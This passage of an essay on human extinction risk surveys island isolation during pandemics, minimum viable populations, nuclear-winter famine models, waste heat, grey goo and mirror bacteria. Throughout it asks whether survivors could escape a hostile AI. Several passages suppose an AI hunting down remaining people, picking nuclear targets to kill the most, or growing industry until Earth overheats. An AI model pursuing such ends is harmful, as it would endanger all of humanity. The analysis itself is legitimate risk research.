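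McLeod and colleagues found only one area in the South Pacific with no reported influenza between 1918 and 1922, the remote Lau and Yasawa islands of Fiji. Remoteness alone protected very few places, even among small islands far apart in the ocean.

*Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* concluded that timely quarantine had become unrealistic for most of the region by 2009, because airlines served every country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands. But in 2020, several island governments stopped most passenger flights. COVID-19 did not spread among residents of Tonga until February 2022, the Marshall Islands until August 2022, or Tuvalu until November 2022. Tuvalu's delay of more than two and a half years gave most of its adults time to get vaccinated.

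These islands kept receiving food and fuel by sea. Tonga's outbreak began among port workers, soon after foreign ships brought aid for victims of a volcanic eruption. An island that depends on imports can close its border to nearly everyone for a few years, but it must keep some outside contact. During both pandemics, the islanders also knew what they were trying to keep out and how it travelled.

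### How few people can recover

A typhoon struck the Pacific atoll of Pingelap in about 1775, and around 20 people survived the storm and the famine that followed. Their descendants repopulated the atoll. One of the survivors carried a gene for total colour blindness, which is very rare elsewhere but now affects 4% to 10% of the islanders.

The formula for gene copies also gives the share of genetic variation that a population keeps, ignoring new mutations. A population with an effective size of 20 loses only 2.5% of its variation in one generation. At an effective size of 50, a population loses about 10% in ten generations and about 63% in a hundred. Staying small for a long time is therefore much more damaging than a brief crash, although a brief crash can still make a harmful gene common, as it did on Pingelap.

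Some animals survive for a long time with little genetic variation. Chan, Anderson and Hadly (2006), in *Bayesian Estimation of the Timing and Severity of a Population Bottleneck*, used ancient DNA to study a burrowing rodent in Patagonia. Its effective number of females fell from about 95,000 to fewer than 300, and the species then survived for at least 2,000 years. Rodents breed far faster than people, so they can replace losses more quickly.

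Published estimates of the minimum viable population for humans range from about 100 to more than 40,000. Marin and Beluffi put the number at 98, while the anthropologist Cameron Smith put it at 14,000 to 44,000 for a spaceship voyage lasting about five generations.

The estimates differ so much mainly because the researchers had different goals. Marin and Beluffi looked for the smallest crew that could avoid dying out on a voyage of thousands of years if its members followed rules about who could have children together. Smith wanted the travellers to arrive healthy and genetically diverse, even if a disaster killed many of them on the way.

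Converting effective size to headcount adds more disagreement. Under ordinary genetic rules of thumb, a group needs 100 people if the target effective size is 50 and effective size is half the headcount, but 10,000 if the target is 1,000 and effective size is only a tenth of the headcount.

Space crews are also a poor guide to the survivors of a catastrophe, because mission planners can choose young, healthy people with complementary skills. Disaster survivors are whoever happened to be in the right place, but on Earth they have air, soil and perhaps neighbours. Rodriguez's range of 100 to 1,000 people is plausible for a group that already knows how to feed itself and is not attacked.

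### Peoples who avoid outsiders

In 2025 the campaign group Survival International counted at least 196 uncontacted Indigenous groups in ten countries, most of them in the Amazon. "Uncontacted" groups avoid sustained contact with outsiders, though many have met outsiders before or use metal that came from them. The counts come from sightings, abandoned camps and aerial photographs, so nobody knows exactly how many groups or people there are.

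The Sentinelese live on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal and probably number between 50 and 200. They hunt, fish and gather everything they need, so the collapse of the world's power grids or shipping would hardly affect them. They also survived the 2004 tsunami, and are obvious candidates to live through a disaster that ended civilization elsewhere, if any people could.

The isolation of the Sentinelese, who live on North Sentinel Island, depends on India's decision to leave them alone. The government forbids anyone to approach the island, and the Sentinelese use arrows to drive away anyone who does. They could not keep out a modern army. They probably also have little immunity to common infections. After loggers made contact with the Nahua of Peru in 1984, more than half of them died within a few years, mostly from respiratory disease.

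An isolated people in the Brazilian state of Rondônia could survive without the outside world until outsiders wanted their land. Attackers, probably ranchers, killed the last of one man's companions, and he then lived alone for about 26 years. Brazilian officials knew roughly where he was and protected the forest around him. They found him dead in his hammock in 2022.

### What 200,000 years of survival can prove

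*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this fact to limit how high the risk from natural causes can have been. If the annual rate of extinction is a constant *μ*, the probability that a species survives for *t* years is

*P*(survival) = e^(−*μt*).

A high rate would have made 200,000 years of survival very unlikely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set this probability at one in a million, which gives

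*μ* = ln(1,000,000)/200,000 = 0.000069,

or about one chance in 14,000 a year. They conclude that the true rate is almost certainly lower. If they rule out only rates that would have given humans less than a one in ten chance of lasting this long, the limit falls to about 1 in 87,000 a year. It falls again to 1 in 870,000 if they count the two million years for which the genus *Homo* has existed.

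One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. If a thousand humanlike species had arisen and all but one had died out, the last species would still find that its ancestors had survived every threat. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because some histories leave nobody to study them.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this bias matters by supposing that a species must develop science before it can examine its own past. If science has a constant chance of appearing each year, correcting for the bias raises the strictest limit only to about 1 in 12,000. The correction is small because a very dangerous world would leave few old species. If species typically died out within 1,000 years but took a million years on average to develop science, nearly all of the rare ones that succeeded would have done so early. They would therefore look back on about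 1,000 years of survival rather than 200,000.

This reasoning fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop, because every species able to ask the question would then have a long survival record, however dangerous its world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a rigid timetable implausible, noting that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe. But farming later began independently in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that a shared condition such as climate partly controlled the timing. The bias could therefore be somewhat larger than in their preferred model.

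Other evidence also supports a low natural extinction rate. The median estimate of how long other human species and their close relatives lasted is 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for missing fossils. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide strike the Earth about once every six million years. Very large volcanic eruptions happen more often, once every 17,000 years by one recent estimate, but humans survived the largest of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago, and there is little sign that it nearly wiped them out.

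The limit applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or decreased. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Seth Baum's warning that the limit ignores how old threats might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilization. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make a similar point about disease, which modern travel can spread much further. They calculate that modern conditions would have to raise the natural risk by a factor of at least 14 for a natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year.

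Falling birth rates could be a new, nonviolent danger. Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, calculate that humans would die out by 2394 if the ratio of young children to adults kept falling by 7.5% every five years. Such a steady decline over almost four centuries seems unlikely, but the species' long survival is not evidence against it, because earlier generations did not have modern birth control.

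### An opponent that comes back

The same formula shows that we can learn little from the survival record about a recent danger. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, which rules out only an annual extinction risk above about 1 in 35, by the same modest standard that gives 1 in 87,000 for natural causes. Superintelligence does not yet exist, so *t* is zero, e^(−*μt*) equals one whatever *μ* is, and the survival record is compatible with any level of risk from it.

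Unlike past disasters, an intelligent opponent could also search for the people it had missed. Officials kept influenza out of American Samoa by holding ships in the harbour, but such an opponent could look for another way in. It could attack again before births had made up the losses, whereas Europeans had years to recover between outbreaks of plague.

Some people survive a natural disaster because they are immune or live in remote places, and they would tend to survive the same disaster again. An opponent that learned why they survived could change its method, though the survivors could also change how they protected themselves.

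## Simulations of failing ecosystems, famine and waste heat

An opponent would not need to search for survivors if it destroyed something they all depended on. Every human group needs food, and nearly all food comes from plants, which need sunlight, a tolerable climate and other species. Researchers have modelled how each of these could fail. Most were studying nuclear war or pollution rather than AI, but a failed harvest has much the same effect whatever caused it.

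### How complicated an ecosystem can become

Ecologists in the 1950s tended to think that ecosystems with many species were more stable than simple ones, because a predator with several kinds of prey can survive the loss of one. Gardner and Ashby later ran computer trials on systems of four, seven and ten parts with random connections between them. As they added connections, the systems became unstable quite suddenly. In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, calculated the threshold at which this happens in a large system.

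May imagined *S* species whose numbers were in balance, and calculated what would happen after a small disturbance. Left to itself, each species would return to its usual numbers at a rate of one per unit of time. He then gave each species a probability *C*, the connectance, of affecting any other, and drew the strength of each effect at random. The effects were as likely to be harmful as helpful, and their typical size was *σ*. If *x* is the list of disturbances and *A* is the table of effects, then

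d*x*/d*t* = *Ax*.

The disturbances die away only if every eigenvalue of *A* has a negative real part. An eigenvalue gives the rate at which one pattern of disturbance grows or shrinks. Allesina and Tang (2012), who extended May's work, explain that the eigenvalues of a large random system fill a circle centred on −1, with a radius of *σ*√(*SC*). The whole circle stays on the negative side of zero if

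*σ*√(*SC*) < 1.

Suppose each species affects a tenth of the others, so that *C* is 0.1. With 100 species, the system is stable only if *σ* is below about 0.32, meaning a typical effect is less than a third as strong as a species' own tendency to return to normal. With 1,000 species, the limit falls to 0.1.

Real ecosystems contain thousands of species and persist, so their interactions cannot be random in May's sense. May suggested that arranging species in groups might make such systems more stable. In Gardner and Ashby's trials, systems of 12 species with 15% of the possible links between them were almost never stable. When the same number of links connected species only within three separate groups of four, 35% of the systems were stable.

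Stability also depends on how species interact. Because predators and prey keep each other in check, a system of only predator-prey pairs can tolerate a value of *σ*√(*SC*) up to about 2.75 in Allesina and Tang's analysis, while a mixture of competition and mutualism can tolerate only 0.61. With a connectance of 0.1 and a *σ* of 0.5, the predator-prey system can remain stable with about 300 species, the random one with 40 and the mixture with 14. But Allesina and Tang also found that predator-prey systems were less likely to be stable when they were given the structure of real food webs.

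In an unstable ecosystem, populations move away from their old balance. They may begin to cycle, or settle at new levels after some species have disappeared. Each loss reduces *S*, which brings the remaining species closer to stability. May's result is therefore a reason to expect a disturbed ecosystem to lose some species, but not all of them.

It also implies that a species with links to many others should have weak ones. Humans break this rule because they hunt, farm, poison or displace thousands of species, often with severe effects. An AI industry that spread over the land would break it too.

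### Planetary boundaries and staple crops

Nobody can measure *σ* for the whole planet. Earth scientists instead track particular pressures on the planet and compare them with conditions over the past 11,700 years, when people developed farming and cities. For each pressure they set a planetary boundary, a level beyond which they think the risk of serious change begins to rise.

According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), human activity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* reports that four are in the high-risk zone: climate change, damage to living systems, disrupted nutrient cycles, and synthetic chemicals and other new substances. Land use change, freshwater change and ocean acidification have crossed their boundaries by less. Only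 airborne particles and the ozone layer remain within safe limits globally, and the other seven are all getting worse.

Critics object most to the boundary for living systems. The ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm argued in 2018 that nobody had found a global threshold at which the loss of species suddenly causes collapse. Barry Brook and colleagues had earlier argued that such a threshold was unlikely on land, since ecosystems on different continents are only weakly connected and respond differently to local pressures. Johan Rockström, who led the work that introduced the boundaries, replied with colleagues that a boundary is a precautionary limit and need not be a tipping point. If so, crossing seven of them is good evidence of growing danger but little evidence about whether people could die out.

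ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey by Kareiva and Carranza, who argue that civilization would survive biodiversity loss unless it was extreme, such as a loss of 90%. He also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's view that continuing environmental damage is a source of unknown threats. The two views are compatible, because Kareiva and Carranza consider effects that researchers can trace, while Ord is concerned with effects they may have missed.

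Food supplies depend on far fewer species than ecosystems contain. Cereals provide about half of the calories available to people, and an overlapping group of maize, rice, wheat, soybeans and marine fish provides almost half. A wheat disease would spare rice, and a drought in one region would spare harvests elsewhere, but a loss of sunlight would damage all these crops in the same year. Even subsistence farmers could not survive several years without a harvest.

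### From soot to hunger

The most detailed models of such a loss concern nuclear war. Burning cities could produce firestorms, fires intense enough to draw in air from all sides and send smoke high into the atmosphere. Rain soon removes soot from the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere is above the weather and can block sunlight for years. People call severe cooling from this soot a nuclear winter.

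ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. They reached it by linking several models. They began with an assumed amount of soot and used a climate model to calculate the changes in temperature, rain and sunlight. They fed these changes into models of the four main crops and of sea fisheries, and then estimated how many calories each country would have. Their table of results includes these cases:

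| Soot in the stratosphere | Warheads used | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first three cases represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the last represents a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. In the last case, air over the world's farmland cools by up to 14.8 °C, and three to four years after the war the main crops yield about 90% fewer calories than usual. Fish catches fall less, but fish supply too little food to make up the difference.

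The number of deaths depends heavily on how people respond. Xia and colleagues assume that countries stop trading food, people eat all stored food in the first year, and half the grain now fed to animals goes to people instead. They also assume that each country gives 1,911 calories a day to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest. If every country shared its food, wasted none and fed no crops to animals, everyone would have enough to eat even with 47 million tonnes of soot.

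Their calculation leaves out farmers switching to hardier crops, which would lower the death toll, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would raise it. It also omits frost, the loss of pollinators and the extra ultraviolet radiation that a damaged ozone layer would let through. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a war producing five million tonnes of soot would cause between 5,300 and 9,800 additional deaths from skin cancer within 10 to 15 years. That is a tiny number compared with deaths from the famine, but the radiation's effect on crops is still unknown. The calculation also leaves out the possibility, described in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, that even a limited war could cause water, power and financial systems to fail far from the fighting.

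In the worst case, 5.3 billion people would die, about 80% of the world population of 6.7 billion that Xia and colleagues used. Between 1.0 and 1.4 billion people would still have food after two years, depending on whether the direct deaths overlap with the famine deaths.

Their count stops before the worst harvests, but a 90% fall would not leave everyone without food. In 2010 the world's food supply came to 2,855 calories per person per day. A tenth of that, perfectly shared, would provide 1,911 calories for

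0.1 × 2,855 × 6.7 billion / 1,911 ≈ 1.0 billion people.

Real sharing would be far from perfect, so the number of survivors could be much lower. But it would have to fall by another factor of about 200,000 to reach the forecasters' threshold of 5,000.

Brian Toon, one of Xia's co-authors, thinks the toll could be higher. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a notice for his lecture at Stanford University, says that deaths from environmental damage and the breakdown of society could approach the planet's population. It compares nuclear winter with the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, which was physically similar but more extreme and caused the extinction of about 75% of known species. However, ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions scholars who believe that some human populations would survive such an impact.

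### How much soot would rise

All the results in the table assume that the soot reaches the stratosphere, but researchers disagree about how much would. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes wide agreement that a large amount there would cool the planet substantially.

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to calculate how much soot would rise in a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, they modelled the fireball, the spread of the fire and the resulting climate. Earlier studies had assumed about five million tonnes of soot. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares their work with a study by Mills and colleagues, who predicted a global nuclear winter. Reisner's group found smaller effects on the climate and no nuclear winter,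 because they made different assumptions about the soot and the kind of fire.

Alan Robock, who works with Xia and Toon, and his colleagues objected that the simulated city contained too little fuel, the wind was too strong and the simulation was too short. The simulation also omitted the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, which can carry smoke higher. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner's group ran the model with a range of fuel loads and defended their choice of wind speed, but accepted that the question about clouds needed further work. Nathanael Tarshish and David Romps later found that condensation greatly affects how high a firestorm's smoke rises, and advised against relying on simulations of dry air. Their result weakens the Los Alamos conclusion for cities where a firestorm forms, but does not show that modern cities would burn in this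 way.

Large wildfires provide a limited test of the nuclear winter models. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 reached the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed it and lifted it further, as the models predict. But the smoke from each contained at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, less than a seven-thousandth of the amount in the models' worst case.

Ross points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at American nuclear weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. He argues that the laboratories benefit from a policy that severe cooling would call into question. This is a reason to examine their work carefully, but we can't infer from it how much soot would rise.

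The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review for the US Congress, did no modelling of its own. It concluded that uncertainty accumulates at each step from the explosions to the famine, and is especially large for the fires and for how people would respond. Past city fires may be a poor guide to future ones because building materials have changed, and nobody has good data on how much there is to burn in modern cities. *COMBUST* (2025) partly fills this gap by estimating the combustible mass of buildings across most of the United States.

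The National Academies' largest scenario uses 2,000 warheads, fewer than half of the 4,400 in Xia's worst case. Their committee thought attackers would be more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them, and recommended also studying attacks on a mix of urban and other targets. This suggests that Xia's 150 million tonnes of soot is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess for a war started by people. An AI that wanted to kill as many people as possible might choose different targets. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

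### Islands and food that needs little sunlight

Xia and colleagues found that Australia could feed its people even with 150 million tonnes of soot. Australians rely heavily on wheat, and simulated wheat grew about as well as before, or better, in the cooler climate. New Zealand also suffered less than most countries. The result for Australia depends partly on how one crop model treats spring wheat. Both countries would probably receive many refugees.

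In a 2022 study, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson looked for other places that might keep a complex society running. They identified islands that could feed themselves through a severe nuclear winter, then compared them on other measures of resilience. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu did best. About 35 million people live in these five countries. If only they survived, about 99.6% of people would die, but far more would remain than humanity needs to recover.

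Enough food might not keep these societies intact. Boyd and Wilson examined New Zealand in detail and found that it depended on imported fuel and on manufactured parts it could not make. Without these supplies, it could produce plenty of milk and grain but be unable to move them to its cities. People on the farms could survive, but New Zealand would be a weaker base for rebuilding civilization.

Some of the fallout would reach distant places. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* (Piacente, 2026) reports on a simulation of a war on the border between Ukraine and Russia, in which about 40% of the long-lived radioactive material attached to the soot came down in the Southern Hemisphere. The simulation assumed five million tonnes of soot rather than calculating the amount from the fires, so it does not help settle the dispute about how much would rise. According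 to Toon's lecture notice, fallout would kill about a tenth as many people as the explosions, so fallout alone is unlikely to threaten distant islands.

People could also eat mushrooms grown on dead wood, protein made by bacteria from natural gas, and sugar made in factories from plant fibre. Florian Jehn and colleagues (2024) simulated seaweed farms after a nuclear war and found that seaweed would still grow in tropical seas. They estimated that within 9 to 14 months the farms could expand to supply the equivalent of 45% of human food demand, counting seaweed used for animal feed and fuel as well as food. The main limit was how quickly people could build the farms.

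None of these foods has fed a large population in an emergency. Most need factories, electricity or ships, which a war might destroy and an opponent would have reason to attack. But a small community can grow mushrooms or gather seaweed without much industry, so these foods do more to improve the odds that somebody survives than the odds that everyone does.

RAND's researchers also judged that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it unlikely to cause extinction directly, but says it would severely weaken the world's ability to respond to other threats. An AI that had started the war could still be there after the soot cleared, which would happen within about a decade.

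### The heat from a growing industry

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, which the Earth can radiate into space only by becoming warmer. Humans use about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts) of power, roughly 1/6,000 of the 120,000 terawatts of sunlight that the Earth absorbs, so this waste heat has almost no effect on the global temperature today.

Waste heat would matter if power use grew for long enough. Power use would have to double about six times, to 1,200 terawatts or 60 times its present level, to equal 1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. At 2.3% growth a year, it doubles about every 30 years. An AI might build machines that make more machines, and their numbers could double much faster. The table compares steady growth of 2.3% a year with an industry that starts at today's power use and doubles every year.

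| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Watts per square metre | Years at 2.3% growth | Years if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4 | 180 | 6 |
| 5% | 12 | 251 | 8 |
| 10% | 24 | 281 | 9 |
| 20% | 47 | 312 | 10 |

The watts come from dividing the heat by the Earth's surface area, which is about 510 trillion square metres. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has an effect of about 3.9 watts per square metre, and ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the likely warming from such a doubling as 2.5 to 4 °C. If waste heat warms the planet by a similar amount per watt, then 2.4 watts would eventually add

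(2.4/3.9) × 2.5 to (2.4/3.9) × 4, or about 1.5 to 2.5 °C.

This would come on top of warming from greenhouse gases. It would be very harmful but would leave most of the world habitable.

For waste heat equal to 5% of absorbed sunlight, the same method gives about 8 to 12 °C of warming. The climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that 7 °C of warming would make some small areas so hot and humid at times that even a healthy person resting in the shade could not survive. At 11 to 12 °C, these areas would include the places where most people now live. People could retreat to cold regions, high ground or cooled buildings, so billions might die without humanity going extinct. The estimate of 8 to 12 °C may be too low. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a model in which a high concentration of carbon dioxide breaks up low clouds that reflect sunlight, adding another 8 °C.

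Beyond some point, the Earth could no longer get rid of extra heat by warming a little more. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and a very moist atmosphere can radiate only a limited amount into space. If the surface receives more than that, it keeps warming until the oceans evaporate. In climate models, this limit is very roughly 10% to 20% more energy than the Earth absorbs now. No natural refuge, farm, fishery or isolated tribe on the surface would survive. Unlike nuclear winter, this would lead directly to extinction, and it would take only about ten doublings of waste heat.

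The oceans would delay the warming because they take decades to heat up fully. The delay would help people much less if the industry doubled every year, since each year's heat would about equal that of all previous years combined. An industry that had reached 1% would reach 20% four years later, so people would have little time to act after noticing the first effects.

The assumption of continued growth is less certain than the physics. No country has kept doubling its power use every year for a decade. Factories take ore, fuel and time to build, and a shortage of any of these could slow an expansion long before heat did. The amount of heat also depends on the source of power. Nuclear reactors, fossil fuels and energy beamed down from space all add heat to the surface. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, and add heat only where they are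 darker than whatever they cover. An industry that ran on these panels would run out of land before it boiled the oceans, but it might take over people's farmland.

Computers also have to be kept cool, so their owner would have its own reason to stop adding heat before the planet became too hot. It could instead offset the heat by reflecting an equal amount of sunlight back into space, but offsetting waste heat equal to 20% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would also deprive crops of a fifth of their light.

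An AI could also move its industry off Earth, where it could radiate heat directly into space. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so an AI that wanted to keep expanding would have much more to gain there. It might still not spare the Earth for people's sake, and it would have to build its first factories and launch sites here. The heat that people faced would depend on how large that industry grew before further expansion moved off Earth.

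## Self-copying machines and mirror organisms as threats to the biosphere

Factories and power stations are large and take years to build, so people would notice them spreading. Some writers worry more about machines or microbes too small to see, which would multiply by feeding on living things.

Remoteness would protect people less from a self-copying machine or mirror organism than from a hunter, which has to find each survivor. Something that copied itself from the matter around it would spread wherever it found food, and even the most remote people live among plants, animals and soil. If nothing ate it and no immune system recognised it, its numbers would not fall as people became rare, because it could feed on much of the rest of the living world, as a subsidised predator lives on other food when its prey is scarce.

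### Drexler's warning

According to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, the mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1940s and 1950s that a machine could in principle carry everything it needed to copy itself. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who lectured on such machines in 1972, was perhaps one of the first scientists to worry about their possible consequences, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004).

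The engineer Eric Drexler applied the idea to molecules in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined machines smaller than a cell that would put molecules together one at a time and could copy themselves. He warned that artificial "plants" might crowd out real ones with leaves that no animal could eat, and that tough artificial "bacteria" might blow about like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People call this outcome "grey goo". According to Encyclopedia.pub, it takes up only two paragraphs and a note in the book.

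### How fast machines could consume the biosphere

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, made a first attempt to put numbers on the danger. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. He estimated that all living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, of which 23% is carbon. Machines made mostly of carbon could therefore reach a total mass of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. The smallest machine he thought plausible would weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. If each machine takes a time *τ* to make its own mass in new machines, and the new parts start work at once, a single machine's descendants would consume the biosphere in

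*τ* × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 76*τ*.

Freitas thought the replication time *τ* could be as short as 100 seconds, which gives just over two hours. The fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes to divide, and they can digest only certain foods.

Several things would slow the machines down. They would need about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point if they drifted on the wind at ten metres a second. The designs of the time also needed more sulphur than living things or rocks readily supply, which could make copying up to 41 times slower, though another design might need less. Plants would also grow back, and Freitas estimated that the machines would have to consume between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year to outpace this regrowth.

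Freitas thought that waste heat would limit their speed more tightly. He assumed that building a kilogram of machines would release about 100 million joules, so that consuming the biosphere would release up to

5 × 10¹⁵ kg × 100,000,000 J/kg = 5 × 10²³ J.

Over 20 months this is about 10,000 terawatts, or 500 times the power that humans use. Freitas calculated that it would warm the Earth by about 4 °C, enough for people to notice quickly. Faster machines would produce more heat, and temperatures above the boiling point of water would start to degrade the biomass they consume. The table gives his minimum times for the last round of copying, in which the machines double in number and consume the rest of the biosphere.

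| Heat released per kilogram built | Time if the Earth warms by about 4 °C | Time if the surface reaches 100 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million joules | 20 months | 12 days |
| 10 million joules | 2 months | 28 hours |
| 1 million joules | 6 days | 3 hours |
| 0.1 million joules | 14 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas left greenhouse gases out of this calculation. By the method used earlier for waste heat from industry, 10,000 terawatts would eventually warm the planet by 12 to 20 °C, though the oceans would delay much of that. The heat would make the machines easier to detect, as he points out, but it would also put people in more danger.

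Warming of 4 °C would alert people to the machines but would not stop them, and more efficient machines would give less warning. Freitas knew of no design that could reach the bottom row of the table, but he calculated that living things use about 38 million joules to fix a kilogram of carbon. Machines that efficient would need less than eight months instead of 20.

The computer scientist Hal Finney (2000) raised this problem within weeks, in *Freitas on Gray Goo*. He was grateful for the hard numbers, but objected that Freitas had matched crude attackers against extremely advanced defenders. The attackers were less efficient than green plants, while the defenders were tiny robots that could inspect every cell on the planet. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), later one of the best-known writers on AI risk, replied the next day that Finney was right.

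One of Freitas's own cases is also hard to reconcile with his conclusion that people could detect every kind of attack early. He considered machines that floated in the air and blocked sunlight. If they spread evenly from the start, they could black out the sky in two days. Instruments would notice the dimming at 1% of full darkness, only 3.5 hours before the blackout was complete. He hoped that better dust monitors might detect the machines at a hundred-millionth of their final amount. At the same rate of growth, that would give about 14 hours' warning, which would help only if defences were already in place.

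Freitas and Ralph Merkle later wrote that effective defences should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. They opposed a ban on the research because they expected that such a ban would fail and hold back the people working on defences. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted the technology to be given up, thought a worldwide defensive shield would be too dangerous to use.

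### Whether such machines are possible

By 2004 Drexler no longer thought that molecular manufacturing needed machines that could copy themselves in the wild. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), an announcement of a paper he published that year, such manufacturing could be inherently safe, although the laws of physics do not rule out runaway replicators. This makes an accident less likely, since nobody would need to build runaway replicators, but someone might still build them deliberately.

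Some chemists and physicists doubted that the machines could work. In 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that a machine could not control a reaction by holding a single atom. It would have to hold the neighbouring atoms too, and there is no room at that scale for so many "fingers". The fingers, also made of atoms, would stick to whatever they picked up. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes already assemble molecules precisely. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce most of the hard materials Drexler had in mind. The physicist Richard Jones argued that cell machinery works because it is soft and exploits the constant jostling of molecules, and that this jostling would make rigid machines unreliable.

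The dispute is unsettled, and in 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the eventual speed and accuracy of such manufacturing could not yet be predicted. Bacteria prove that things this small can copy themselves, but in billions of years they have not become grey goo, perhaps because an organism that could digest everything could not also grow quickly everywhere. This is only a weak reason for doubt about artificial versions, because engineers have built things that evolution never produced, such as jet engines.

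Molecular machines remain popular in stories of AI takeover because an AI could use them to reach everybody and to replace the human workers who keep its hardware running. Writers who rely on them seldom claim that people are close to building them, only that a superintelligence could work out how. Intelligence would not help if Smalley was right that the chemistry is impossible, though it might help a great deal if the machines are possible but very hard to design. Even then, a superintelligence would probably need experiments to find out which designs worked.

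### Life built the other way round

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA and RNA from "right-handed" components. Biological molecules work by fitting together, so an enzyme often cannot bind the mirror image of its usual target.

A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. None exists, and ordinary life could not evolve into one, because evolution works in small steps and this change would have to happen all at once. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued that nobody should make one. Some of the group's 38 scientists had once hoped to do so, and most of the group were at first sceptical that mirror bacteria could be a major risk.

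Bacteria regularly get through the skin, gut and lungs of healthy people, including through small injuries, and the immune system normally removes them. The researchers argue that it might respond weakly or late to a mirror bacterium, because it recognises bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. The mirror bacterium could then multiply inside the body until it did serious or fatal harm. Most pathogens are adapted to particular hosts because they have to get past those hosts' defences. A mirror bacterium might not need such adaptations, so it could infect people, other animals and plants.

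Outside the body, a mirror bacterium would have few natural enemies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, many predators might be unable to digest it, and most of the antibiotics that other microbes produce might not affect it. Infected animals could carry it to new places. Adamala and colleagues "cannot rule out" that it would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

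Such an organism would meet two of the conditions that let a disease wipe out its host. It would persist in other species and in the environment, and people could catch it from their surroundings no matter how few people were left. The fungus that has killed so many frogs has similar traits, but it attacks only amphibians, and most of the affected species have survived.

### What experiments have measured

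The direct evidence concerns mirror molecules. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted the cutting that normally prepares a protein for display to immune cells, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Stamper's review, *Adaptive immune responses to mirror antigens* (2026), found that published studies mostly report weak or absent responses. Most of the data are old, however, and ordinary amino acids may have contaminated the samples. Such contamination would tend to exaggerate the responses, so correcting for it would probably strengthen the warning about mirror organisms.

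These results allow only an inference about how the body would respond to a whole mirror bacterium. Sweere (2026), in *Innate immune responses to mirror molecules*, expects several early defences to weaken but thinks others may still work, including complement, a set of blood proteins that attack microbes. Kamat (2025), in *Mirror Image Biology*, likewise expects defences that do not depend on handedness, such as the reactive oxygen with which immune cells kill microbes, to remain effective, though perhaps slower. Relative speed could matter a great deal, since a slow defence might still defeat a slow-growing bacterium.

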